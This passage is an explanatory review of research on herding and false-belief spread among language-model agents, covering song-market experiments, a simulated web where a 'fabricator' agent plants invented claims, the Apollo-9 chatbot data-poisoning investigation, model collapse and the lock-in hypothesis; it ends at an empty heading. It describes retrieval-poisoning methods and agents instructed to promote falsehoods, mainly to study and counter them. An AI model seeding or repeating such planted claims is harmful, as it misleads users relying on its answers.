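| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With counts alone, the first 30 agents were the better predictor in every model except GPT-5. With ranking, they were the better predictor in all 13 models. Among people, the first 30 participants were the better predictor only with ranking, but the human figures rest on less data. Music Lab's visitors downloaded little more than one song each, so the first 30 people in a world made only about 40 downloads, spread over 48 songs. Thirty agents could make up to 120 recommendations. A noisier early sample predicts later choices less well, even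 if people follow it just as closely.

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark. People listened to songs, chose how many to try and decided whether to download them, whereas agents read lyrics, always picked four and decided whether to recommend them. A fair comparison would need people to do the same task as the agents.

The real gap between models and people in following popularity may, however, be larger than the reported one. When the order was random, people still favoured songs near the top of the list, while most models chose about equally often from every position. Some of the human response to ranking was therefore probably a response to position. This reasoning assumes that showing counts does not itself make agents favour the top of the list, which the researchers suggest testing by listing the least popular songs first.

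They also checked whether the results depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The effects were slightly larger when they lowered it from 1.0 to 0.7 for the non-reasoning models, so random output does not explain the herding.

### Capability scores

Models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other tasks, generally herded less. Scores ranged from 1 for Gemma 3 4B to 48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 in the ranked worlds and −0.55 with counts alone, though the second was just short of statistical significance. For unpredictability relative to each model's own baseline, the correlations were −0.73 and −0.72.

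Reasoning and capability are hard to separate in a sample of 13, since the five reasoning models had an average capability score of 32 and the others 11. GPT-5 nano is a reasoning model but scored only 19. In the ranked worlds, the other four reasoning models all diverged less than every non-reasoning model, but GPT-5 nano did not. This suggests that reasoning alone is not enough to keep divergence low, though the evidence comes from only one model.

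A position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), claims nearly the opposite, that cascades get much stronger as models get larger. It reports that small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The high agreement may not reflect a cascade, though, because copies of one model can agree without one.

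A model's size is also a poor measure of its capability. Hashemi and colleagues tested three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In the ranked worlds, the correlations between songs' popularity and their independent appeal were 0.12, 0.43 and 0.18 respectively, so the middle model's choices stayed closest to its independent judgments.

### Whether the market corrects itself

Early errors matter less if later choices undo them. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) tested whether they do by splitting the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds where people saw download counts, the later half matched the independent ranking better than the earlier half did. The average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the first experiment and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the second. If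 people had ignored the counts, the later figures would have been about 0.79 and 0.75, so the correction was nearly complete in the first experiment and partial in the second.

This is consistent with the original finding of unpredictability, because a market can restore the right order of songs while still exaggerating the leading songs' shares by different amounts in different worlds.

Van de Rijt argues that an inferior option can stay ahead permanently only if people choose it at a rate at least equal to its current popularity. In his example, only 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but by accident 95% of the first group chose it. If the next group's choices fall halfway between its own taste and the popularity it sees, 55% choose A. With groups of equal size, A's overall popularity falls to 75%, so 45% of the third group choose it. A keeps losing ground even though each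 new group is influenced by earlier choices.

Hashemi and colleagues applied the same half-split test to the agents and found no such consistent recovery. Some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and the average change in the ranked worlds was close to zero. Models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves either. Popularity remained positively correlated with independent appeal in every population, so the agents' own judgments always kept some influence.

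The researchers acknowledge that longer runs might show a correction. An extension of van de Rijt's example shows how slow that correction could be. Suppose each agent makes one choice and gives popularity a weight *w* and its own taste the remaining 1 − *w*. After *n* choices, an option's excess popularity is roughly proportional to 1 / *n*^(1 − *w*). If the option is 40 percentage points too popular after 30 choices, then after 720 choices the excess is about 8 points when *w* is 0.5, but about 29 when *w* is 0.9. Both markets would eventually correct, but after 720 choices the market with *w* at 0.9 would look much like a permanent lock-in.

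Researchers may be able to estimate this weight before running a whole population of agents. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found that one agent's measured responses predicted how far posts spread through simulated social networks. The prediction failed if the measurement ignored how many of the agent's contacts had shared the post.

Limited attention can also prevent a correction. In a new experiment with 5,068 people, van de Rijt gave the less-liked answer to each of seven questions a false early lead of about 93%. The better-liked answer overtook it every time. In a later version, people saw only the answers that two earlier participants had chosen, and the less-liked answer kept its lead on two of the seven questions.

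The agents faced a milder restriction, since they could see every title but read only four lyrics. When Hashemi and colleagues let them read 12, average divergence in the ranked worlds fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Unpredictability fell less, from the equivalent of 57% of recommendations to 48%. Narrow attention therefore explains part of the herding, but the markets still differed greatly from one another when agents read more lyrics.

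### From taste to facts

No song in this market is the correct answer. A song's "appeal" is the share of recommendations it gets when agents cannot see the counts, so a departure from this baseline is not an error. The counts are also accurate. An agent that took 300 recommendations for 300 independent opinions would be double counting, but the agents returned only song choices and yes-or-no answers, which don't show whether any of them did this. Popularity comes up in all of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning logs, but this doesn't show how strongly the model treated it as evidence.

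Following the counts could be sensible for an agent that can read only four of 48 lyrics. Van de Rijt suggests that Music Lab's later visitors found better songs this way. To distinguish useful guidance from shared error, an experiment would need to use questions with known answers and compare agents' accuracy with and without the counts. Giving each agent private evidence of known strength would also help, because researchers could then calculate how far a careful reasoner should follow the others.

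*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, by Frey and van de Rijt, reports an experiment of this kind with people, who answered in turn. In one session, the majority was right on 17 of 25 questions when people saw earlier answers and on 24 when they did not. Majorities did better without earlier answers in every session except one, which was a tie. Yet according to EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary of the research, seeing earlier answers made individual votes more accurate on average. Someone who checked only individual accuracy would have concluded that seeing earlier answers helped.

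In a second experiment, 100 people answered each question. The group eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones a wrong early majority lasted to the end. A hundred answers may be too few to rule out a slow recovery, but the difference fits the idea that correction depends on how strong people's own evidence is.

Language models may also behave differently when a question has a right answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed models the answers of seven peers. When all seven gave the same wrong answer, models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted it 7% of the time, compared with 28% for those with 4 billion or fewer. In the song market, however, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model diverged more than any other when agents saw counts without ranking. A model that resists wrong answers may therefore still follow others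 in matters of taste, and herding over songs may overstate how readily a model would accept a false statement.

Small and medium models in that study mostly kept following the wrong answer until nearly half of the peers opposed it. People needed less support to resist in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, which van de Rijt reanalysed. Agreement with an obviously wrong answer fell from 37% to 9% when one other person gave the right answer. Such models would be slow to start correcting a shared error, because the first dissenters would persuade few others.

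The evidence is less reassuring for harder judgments. *POIROT* (2026) describes agents that had to identify which component had caused a failure in a multi-agent system. Reading one another's assessments made them more unanimous in all nine configurations tested. On one set of cases, from a trading system, it made the diagnosis worse in about half of the cases and corrected none. The agents kept their original suspect and added the one their peers had named, whereas people in a classic information cascade abandon their own judgment.

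A test on facts would also need populations that mix models, because every world in the song market ran a single model. Agents built on different models might disagree more than copies of one model do, or they might share enough training to follow one another anyway. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can overturn the preferences models have individually, and that such effects do not grow steadily with group size. Results from worlds of 720 agents may therefore not hold for a team of five.

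## A fabricated claim that outlives its source in a network of agents

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 540 false claims, whereas the song market had no right answers. Each claim is about something invented, such as a new member of a real pop group or a largest prime number, and the claims range from highly plausible to impossible.

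In the main setting, six agents running on the same language model share a simulated web. One of them, the *fabricator*, has instructions to promote the claim. The other five are "honest" only in the sense that they have no instructions to favour either side, so they may still accept and repeat the claim. At the start, the web contains real background pages on the topic, none of which mentions the invented thing.

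### One round, and one claim

In an opening round, the fabricator alone sends a message and publishes an article. Ten rounds follow, each with four steps:

1. **Search.** Each agent searches the web for the claim and sees excerpts from the top three results.
2. **Speak.** It considers the results, its neighbours' messages and its own notes. It then accepts the claim, rejects it or says it is uncertain, and gives its main reason in at most 30 words.
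3. **Update memory.** It rewrites its private notes, in at most 300 words.
4. **Publish.** The fabricator publishes another article, and so does every honest agent that accepted the claim. Other agents can find these articles from the next round on.

The six agents search a collection that includes their own articles, so a belief loop can involve any number of them. An agent can find its own article, or a claim can pass through all six agents before returning to the first.

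In one trial with Claude Sonnet 5, the claim was that Amazon runs an internal drone-delivery research division called Project Bindweed. The fabricator's first article combined this claim with a real figure from a background page, Amazon's capital spending of about $61.1 billion in 2022. In round 1, an honest agent found this article and two background pages, and said it was uncertain because only one source named the project.

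In round 2, the same agent's search returned two articles that named the project. Two of its three neighbours were still uncertain and wanted a second source, but the agent accepted the claim, reasoning that "two independent sources" now confirmed it, and published an article saying so. But the second article must have come from the fabricator or from an agent that had accepted the fabricator's claim, so the agent had counted the same source twice.

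In a trial with GPT-5.5, honest agents supplied the extra sources themselves. The claim was that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Rowan in 2022. One agent was uncertain in round 1, when its only source was the fabricator's article. In round 2, its search returned three articles about the Rowan, one by the fabricator and two by honest agents, and it accepted the claim. Both this agent and the one in the Bindweed trial had sensibly waited for more evidence, but they counted articles without checking where the articles came from.

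### Acceptance after ten rounds

Yu and colleagues also asked each model about every claim with no sources, messages or notes. The table compares the results for six of the ten models. The figures after interaction are averages over three network layouts.

| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
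| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

When the ten models were asked alone, acceptance ranged from 0 to 9.1%. After the agents interacted, it ranged from 33.7%, for Claude Opus 5 in a network of two communities, to 96.0%, for Qwen3-32B in a network where every agent heard from every other. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen family, acceptance rose from 85.0% with 8 billion parameters to 94.5% with 32 billion.

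The figures for models asked alone are low partly because the researchers dropped any claim that a small Qwen model accepted without evidence. More importantly, the models asked alone had no search results, so comparing them with the network doesn't separate the effect of reading the fabricator's articles from the effect of talking to other agents.

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Yu and colleagues separated the two by showing Qwen3-8B ten search results, with no other agents involved, and varying how many of them a fabricator had written. With one fabricated article among the ten, the model accepted 88.1% of claims, compared with 84.4% after ten rounds in a fully connected network. For this model, reading one planted article was enough to produce the whole effect. Repetition still mattered somewhat, since acceptance rose to at least 98% with five or more fabricated articles.

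Accepting a claim on this evidence is sometimes reasonable. A person who read a detailed article about a cheap wristband, and found nothing against it, would probably believe that the wristband existed. The same reasoning doesn't justify accepting impossible claims, but the four Qwen models accepted 82.4% of those on average, compared with 97.8% of the highly plausible ones. Some agents did use what they knew to reject false claims. In a trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an honest agent rejected the claim about a largest prime because Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes.

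The strongest models were harder to fool when the fabricator was weaker. When Qwen3-8B replaced a fabricator running on the same model as the honest agents, acceptance in a fully connected network fell from 47.2% to 10.0% for Claude Opus 5, from 34.0% to 17.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 52.3% to 30.6% for GPT-5.5. The Qwen test used only 100 of the claims, but the differences for Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 are large. Acceptance by the two Llama models rose with the Qwen fabricator, which suggests that the quality of the planted articles matters and that Qwen3-8B writes more convincing ones than the Llama models.

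### What keeps the claim alive

Yu and colleagues tested whether agents would keep accepting a claim that had already spread after its fabricator stopped. In trials with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the fabricator stopped before its turn in round 5, but its articles stayed on the web and the honest agents kept their notes. Acceptance moved by at most 0.8 percentage points between rounds 5 and 10 at any level of plausibility. Final acceptance was at most 2.6 points higher when the fabricator stayed active to the end.

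The honest agents may have kept believing the claim because they repeated it to one another, which would be a belief loop. Or they may have kept finding the fabricator's articles, which would persuade them even if no honest agent repeated the claim. The fabricator had published five articles on each claim by the time it stopped, and a search showed only three results, so its articles alone could have filled every search for the rest of the trial.

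Yu and colleagues measured the contribution of each channel by switching channels off. These trials used Qwen3-8B, and the fabricator stayed active throughout.

| Information available to agents | Final acceptance |
|---|---|
| Own notes | 6.6% |
| Messages | 27.5% |
| Messages and notes | 29.8% |
| Web search | 85.0% |
| Web search and notes | 86.0% |
| Web search and messages | 88.2% |
| All three | 84.4% |

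Acceptance was high when agents could search the web and low otherwise. With web search alone, all five honest agents accepted 84.8% of the claims, almost the same as the overall acceptance rate. They were copies of one model reading the same pages, so they could agree without persuading one another.

Honest agents can still influence one another through the web, because they publish there. In another test, Yu and colleagues kept all three channels open but stopped honest agents from publishing. Acceptance fell only from 84.4% to 83.1%, so about one percentage point of the final acceptance depended on honest agents' articles, and most of the rest depended on the false evidence the fabricator had put on the web.

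This probably underestimates how well the loop could sustain the claim by itself. The fabricator was still publishing in that test, so honest agents' articles may have been redundant. None of the published conditions removes the fabricator's articles. A decisive experiment would delete them when the fabricator leaves but keep the honest agents' articles and notes. Acceptance would then stay high if the loop can sustain the claim without the original evidence, and collapse if it can't.

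The loop may also matter more for cautious models. Qwen3-8B usually accepted a claim after reading one article, so further articles could add little. The agents in the Bindweed and Rowan trials accepted a claim only after finding more than one article, and in the Rowan trial honest agents had written most of those articles. Repeating the channel tests with Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5 would show whether this is typical.

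Agents with only notes received no messages and saw no articles, so they had nothing false to remember, and their figure of 6.6% doesn't show that memory is harmless. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested models that did have a false conversation to remember. They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first with no peers present and then after a group of scripted peers had argued for a wrong answer. They also had the conversation summarized and asked the question again with only the summary as background.

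| Model | Wrong alone | Wrong during the conversation | Wrong with only the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 36% | 14% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20% | 29% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 56% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 70% | 88% |

A stored summary can therefore preserve an error after its sources are gone. The summary made the problem worse for Llama-3.1-8B, while GPT-5 recovered completely. These figures come from groups whose members had no special roles. The results for groups with assigned roles, such as an expert who endorses the false answer, are less reliable. For GPT-5 with only the summary, the paper reports an error rate of 39% in that setting, but its figure for how many correct answers the model lost implies an error rate of at most 19%.

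The peers in this experiment follow a script, so the model's answers do not change what they say and there is no belief loop. The experiment shows that notes could have carried a claim through Yu and colleagues' later rounds, but it does not show how much they did so.

### Corrections

Yu and colleagues tested four defences on Qwen3-8B, all in trials where the fabricator stopped at round 5. Two were in place from the start, and two began after round 5, when the claim had already spread.

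| Defence | Starts | Final acceptance | Claims accepted by all five honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently | At the beginning | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official source" labels on background pages | At the beginning | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One refutation article | After round 5 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every honest agent | After round 5 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

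The labels were unlikely to work. They marked the original background pages as official, but those pages did not mention the invented thing, so an agent that trusted them more still had no reason to reject the claim.

The single refutation article did better, cutting acceptance of the claim by 27 points even though it was outnumbered. By the end of round 5, the fabricator had published five articles and the honest agents could have published up to 25. But an agent had to find the refutation among its three search results, while the broadcast correction reached every honest agent directly.

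The broadcast also made unanimous acceptance less common. Without a defence, nearly all acceptance of the claim came from groups in which all five honest agents accepted it. After the broadcast, about three fifths of the remaining acceptance came from groups in which only some of them did.

It is unclear whether the agents weighed the broadcast as evidence or just obeyed it. The broadcast was a fact-check notice in which the platform stated that a review had found the claim false and told agents not to treat it as fact. Every claim in the study was false, so the notice was always right. A mistaken notice might make agents abandon a true claim just as readily, and a platform would need to test this before relying on broadcasts.

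### When no agent keeps lying

In many groups of agents, no agent fabricates claims, and errors come from sources such as a bad search result. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied this case using groups of three agents and questions about common sense, moral judgment and facts. Some of the agents read a false passage about the question, but none were instructed to deceive.

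The researchers compared each debate with a baseline in which three copies of the model answered separately and the majority answer counted. The same number of copies read the false passage in both conditions. When one copy in three had read it, debate was never significantly better than the independent vote. On the moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed copy sometimes persuaded copies that would otherwise have outvoted it.

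Debate helped when two or all three agents had read the passage. It raised accuracy by up to 24 points over the independent vote when the agents voted at the end, and by up to 29 when the last speaker's answer counted as the group's. Debate helped GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on all three kinds of question, but helped Llama-3.3-70B on only some.

This is good evidence that discussion can correct errors, including errors that every member starts with. The agents had probably learned something in training that contradicted the passage, and an objection from one could prompt the others to reconsider. But groups in which every agent had read the false passage were still 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not read it. In a separate test with five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Well-informed majorities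 won mostly by outvoting the others.

Agents that had read the passage had more influence than other agents because they disagreed more often, not because they were especially persuasive. Their influence also depended on when they spoke. Their peers adopted the wrong answer in 24% to 62% of cases when the misinformed agent spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five agents to work out which container an object ended up in. Each agent saw only some of the object's moves, so none could solve the task alone. Before the agents shared any information, no group had a majority for the right answer. When all five were honest, 72.5% of groups reached such a majority. Most of the gain came when the agents first shared what they had seen, and three rounds of discussion added about 11 percentage points. When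 one key witness lied throughout, only 14.2% of groups reached the right answer.

They then used GPT-5.5 and 120 stories to test what happens when a liar leaves early. When the key witness left without testifying, the other four agents found the right answer in 93 stories, or 77.5%. When the witness made one false statement before leaving, the other four found the right answer in only about 31%. Honest agents kept citing the false statement for the rest of the discussion. As in Yu and colleagues' network, the statement stayed in the record after its author had left, so this is as much a case of false evidence persisting as of a self-reinforcing loop.

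Yan and colleagues found that other agents adopted the lying witness's account more often than that of an honest witness who had seen the same final move (71% of statements against 25%). They conclude that false testimony gains an advantage once it enters a discussion. The experiment's design may explain much of this advantage, because every lie made the false location look more recent than the true one, for example by adding one more move at the end. The honest witness's report then looked correct but out of date, and the other agents had no way to check.

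Becker and colleagues found the reverse on common-sense questions. Giving a true passage to one of three agents produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving one to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent produced only 25% to 28% of the damage of giving one to all three. The models could check both passages against what they already knew about the world, but they could not do this with the location of an object in an invented story or a product that appeared only in planted articles.

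The same difference may explain why warnings work in some studies and not in others. A model that doubts a source needs other information to rely on, and it had very little about the invented claims. Yu and colleagues' reminder lowered acceptance by less than 5 points. In Becker and colleagues' debates, a sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all three agents had read the false passage. It did no measurable harm when the passage was true. Xu and colleagues report that their defences, which included prompts to examine sources and further training, reduced the effect of the scripted peers by 74% on average.

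Yan and colleagues brought three observers into the discussion who had seen none of the movements and therefore added doubt but no evidence. Wrong majorities fell by 90%, but right ones also became rarer. More groups ended without an answer, which is an improvement only where a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer.

### The wristband that did not exist

Yu and colleagues modelled their network partly on a real case. On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV showed on its annual consumer-rights programme that planted articles could make chatbots recommend a fake fitness wristband, the Apollo-9. Journalists at China Media Group had invented the product for an investigation (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, China Daily).

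They were investigating *generative engine optimisation*, a set of techniques for influencing which material chatbots retrieve and endorse. According to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026), firms that sell this service claim they can place a client's product prominently in AI answers.

An industry insider working with the broadcaster used a program called Liqing, which anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping site. According to TechRepublic's *China Probe*, which draws on a South China Morning Post report, the program automatically published large numbers of expert reviews, industry rankings and user comments about the Apollo-9. The experts and users were invented too. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that a popular chatbot was recommending the product within hours and several platforms were doing so three days later.

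The reviews, rankings and comments looked like many independent sources but all came from one piece of software, so a chatbot that took their number as evidence was double counting. It is less clear whether a belief loop formed. The later recommendations could mean that some chatbots had picked up text based on other chatbots' answers, but the planted articles may simply have taken longer to reach some search systems. Checking which pages each chatbot retrieved would settle the question. The programme was also made to expose the practice, which was a reason to show attempts that worked, and it can't be used to estimate how often such attempts fail.

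Yu and colleagues' agents made the same kind of recommendation. After the trials, the researchers asked honest agents to name three items in the category a claim concerned, such as three members of the pop group. GPT-5.5 agents included the invented item in 35.5% of answers, Claude Opus 5 agents in 15.3% and Qwen3-32B agents in 75.8%. Letting them search again lowered these figures by only two to five percentage points, because they could still find the false articles.

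After the broadcast, chatbots reportedly identified the Apollo-9 wristband as the fake from the programme when asked about it, because news coverage of the investigation was now easy to find. But the day after the broadcast, a video creator reportedly repeated the trick with a different invented product, and it worked again.

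## Errors that pass between models through training data

The agents in the simulated web found false articles through search. A language model can also pick up a false claim earlier, during training, when developers adjust the model to predict a huge collection of text. People publish text that the model wrote, developers collect it along with other text from the web, and later models learn from it. This belief loop is slow because each cycle requires training a new model.

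### A meaningless phrase in scientific papers

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to image very small structures. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in published research, but no such technique exists. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase to two unrelated accidents.

The first accident happened when two papers from the 1950s were digitised, and the process joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in another. The second was probably a mistranslation. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used "vegetative" instead of "scanning" in their English captions and abstracts.

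According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in 2022 and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in scientific papers. Magazinov found the scanning error and suggested that language models had learned the phrase from it and reproduced it in text for researchers who used them as writing aids. By February 2025, Retraction Watch (2025) had found nearly two dozen articles containing the phrase. It described such oddities as fingerprints of paper mills, businesses that produce fake research. Elsevier, which published one of the articles, first defended the wording and later issued a correction.

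Snoswell and colleagues tested Magazinov's idea by giving language models snippets of the 1950s papers to complete. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. The researchers compared what was known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages, as the most likely source.

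These tests are good evidence that the phrase was in the training data, but weaker evidence of a loop. A model that completes a snippet of a scanned paper may have memorised the scan, and might never use the phrase when a researcher asks for help with a methods section. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could also have learned it from the same scan that GPT-3 did, without reading anything an earlier model wrote. The 2017 and 2019 papers came out before GPT-3, so it can't be the source of the phrase in them. The phrase did become more common in the 2020s, which is consistent with Magazinov's explanation, but the translation error could also have recurred, since most of the articles he found had authors from Iran. To confirm the loop, someone would have to show that a model wrote the phrase into a paper and that a later model learned it from that paper.

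Removing the phrase is hard even though its origin is known. Common Crawl holds millions of gigabytes, more than most researchers outside large companies can process. A keyword filter would delete the articles that explain the error along with those that repeat it. Many developers don't disclose their training data, and Freethink reports that the phrase was traced to Common Crawl only because OpenAI had named the dataset in its GPT-3 paper. The completion test works only for errors that somebody already suspects.

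### Model collapse in the simplest case

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, study what happens when models repeatedly learn from one another. They use *model collapse* to mean the gradual loss of information about the original data, starting with its rarest parts. This loss can occur even in a case as simple as a bell curve.

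Suppose heights in a large population average 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A program measures 100 people, fits a bell curve to their heights and throws the measurements away. A second program draws 100 invented heights from that curve and fits its own curve to them. A third does the same with the second program's curve, and so on.

The curve gets narrower because the heights in a sample are closer to their own average than to the true centre. The sample variance, which is the average squared distance from the sample's average, therefore tends to be too small. With *n* heights, each fit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/*n*, a loss of 1% when *n* is 100. A standard correction removes this bias, but the curve still narrows in a typical run because random changes multiply. For example, a variance that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends at 96% of its starting value.

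The centre drifts because each sample's average differs from the centre of the curve it was drawn from, by about 1 cm at first. The next program starts from that wrong centre and adds its own error, with no correction back to 170 cm.

| Number of fits | Width of the curve (standard deviation) | Typical error of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 10 | 9.5 cm | 3.1 cm |
| 100 | 6.1 cm | 8.0 cm |
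| 500 | 0.8 cm | 10.0 cm |

The widths in the table are square roots of the expected variance. After *t* fits, the expected variance is 100 × (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*, and the expected squared error of the centre is 100 minus that. The curve eventually becomes a narrow spike, typically as far from 170 cm as the height of one person picked at random. The effective sample size has then fallen from the original 100 measurements to 1.

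Shumailov and colleagues also repeatedly trained a small language model on text generated by its previous version. Its performance got worse over the generations, but only slightly if they kept 10% of the original text in each round.

### Adding data without discarding the old

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) challenged the assumption that each new generation of training data replaces the last. Text on the web mostly accumulates, so new synthetic text joins the older human text.

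In the height example, suppose each program adds its 100 invented heights to all the earlier ones, including the real measurements, and fits its curve to the whole collection. By the tenth fit, the new heights are a tenth of the data, so a sampling error of 1 cm moves the centre by 0.1 cm. The squared errors add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The centre's typical error therefore stays below 1.3 cm and the width stays at about 9.9 cm, however many programs take part. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar bound for linear regression, and found in experiments that accumulating data also prevented collapse in language models and image models.

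Adding new measurements also limits the error. If programs kept discarding old data but a tenth of every sample came from newly measured people, the centre's typical error would level off at a little over 2 cm.

By 2025, much of the dispute was about what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) showed in a regression model that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving accuracy. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) counted eight definitions in the literature and argued that the most alarming forecasts rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as developers discarding their real data. These findings are compatible, because error can stay bounded over many generations and still be larger than it would be without synthetic data.

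Other researchers sometimes omit this distinction when they cite this work. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites both the Shumailov and the Gerstgrasser groups for the claim that learning deteriorates as more of the data comes from models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found this deterioration when synthetic data replaced real data, but their main result was that keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it prevents the deterioration.

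### Lost variety and entrenched falsehoods

The curve in the height example loses variety and settles on a wrong centre, but these are separate problems. Suppose 70% of texts use the right name for a technique and 30% use a wrong one, and each new generation of texts copies names at random from the previous one. Chance eventually eliminates one of the names. Random copying favours neither, so the wrong name has a 30% chance of surviving. Variety falls to zero either way, so a researcher who measured only variety could not tell whether the right or wrong name had survived.

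Loss of variety can even remove errors. If a phrase appears once in a thousand sentences, a random sample of a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample would never see it. By this reasoning, a nonsense phrase from about two dozen papers should disappear early. It probably survived in the completion tests because it had no competing continuations there. Although the phrase is rare in scientific writing as a whole, it may have been almost the only continuation of those snippets in the training data.

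A false claim can become entrenched even when the training data stays varied, if many texts state it in different words. Evidence of entrenchment therefore has to show that a group of models holds a particular claim, that the claim is false, and that contrary evidence no longer leads the group to revise it.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that people and language models can jointly settle on false beliefs because the models learn from people's views and then repeat those views back to people as expert information.

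In one mathematical model, everyone estimates the same unknown number. In every round, each person makes a new, independent measurement and consults an AI system that combines everyone's estimates. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, so they double count their own earlier estimates, which the answer already includes.

An estimate's *precision*, which is 1 divided by its variance, measures the amount of evidence behind it. Trust determines how much of another's precision a person or AI counts. Suppose an AI and 100 people each count 20% of the other's precision. If each person starts with one unit, the AI adds up 100 × 0.2 = 20 units, and each person then counts 20 × 0.2 = 4 units from the AI, so one unit comes back as four. After five such round trips, it counts as 1,024 units, while a new measurement still adds only one per round.

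If both trust levels were 5%, a unit would come back as a quarter of a unit, and new measurements would eventually outweigh the echoes. In general, with *N* − 1 people and trust levels λ₁ and λ₂, the group locks in when

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's estimate converges to the truth with certainty at or below this threshold, but almost never above it. With the product at 1.1, all 15 numerical simulations settled on a wrong value.

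With 100 people, trust levels just above 10% are enough to reach the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less, so the threshold is harder to reach in large groups than the formula implies. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of people.

A belief can be "false" in this theorem and still be nearly right. In the example with 20% trust, the group settles permanently on roughly the average of everyone's first few measurements. If those measurements have independent errors, the error in the result is typically only about 6% of a single measurement's error. The group's false confidence does more harm because it prevents the group from improving. If everyone's early information shares a mistake that later information would have corrected, the group keeps the mistake.

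#### Simulated conversations

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on a topic from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy of the model summarised all the opinions, and the agents consulted this "authority" before updating their own. A separate model rated each opinion from 0 to 1.

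On all four topics, the agents ended up close together near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, their average started near 0.5. Averaging alone would have kept them in the middle, so the language model must have pushed them in one direction, like the steady bias in the drift formula.

The agents' instructions set their trust in the authority, and the agents received no outside evidence during the simulation, so some convergence was likely from the start. Because the topics were matters of opinion, the simulation shows a loss of variety and a shift towards extremes, but it can't show that a group became locked into a false belief. Qiu and colleagues say that a more realistic version should give agents new evidence as well as the authority's view.

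#### Real conversations with ChatGPT

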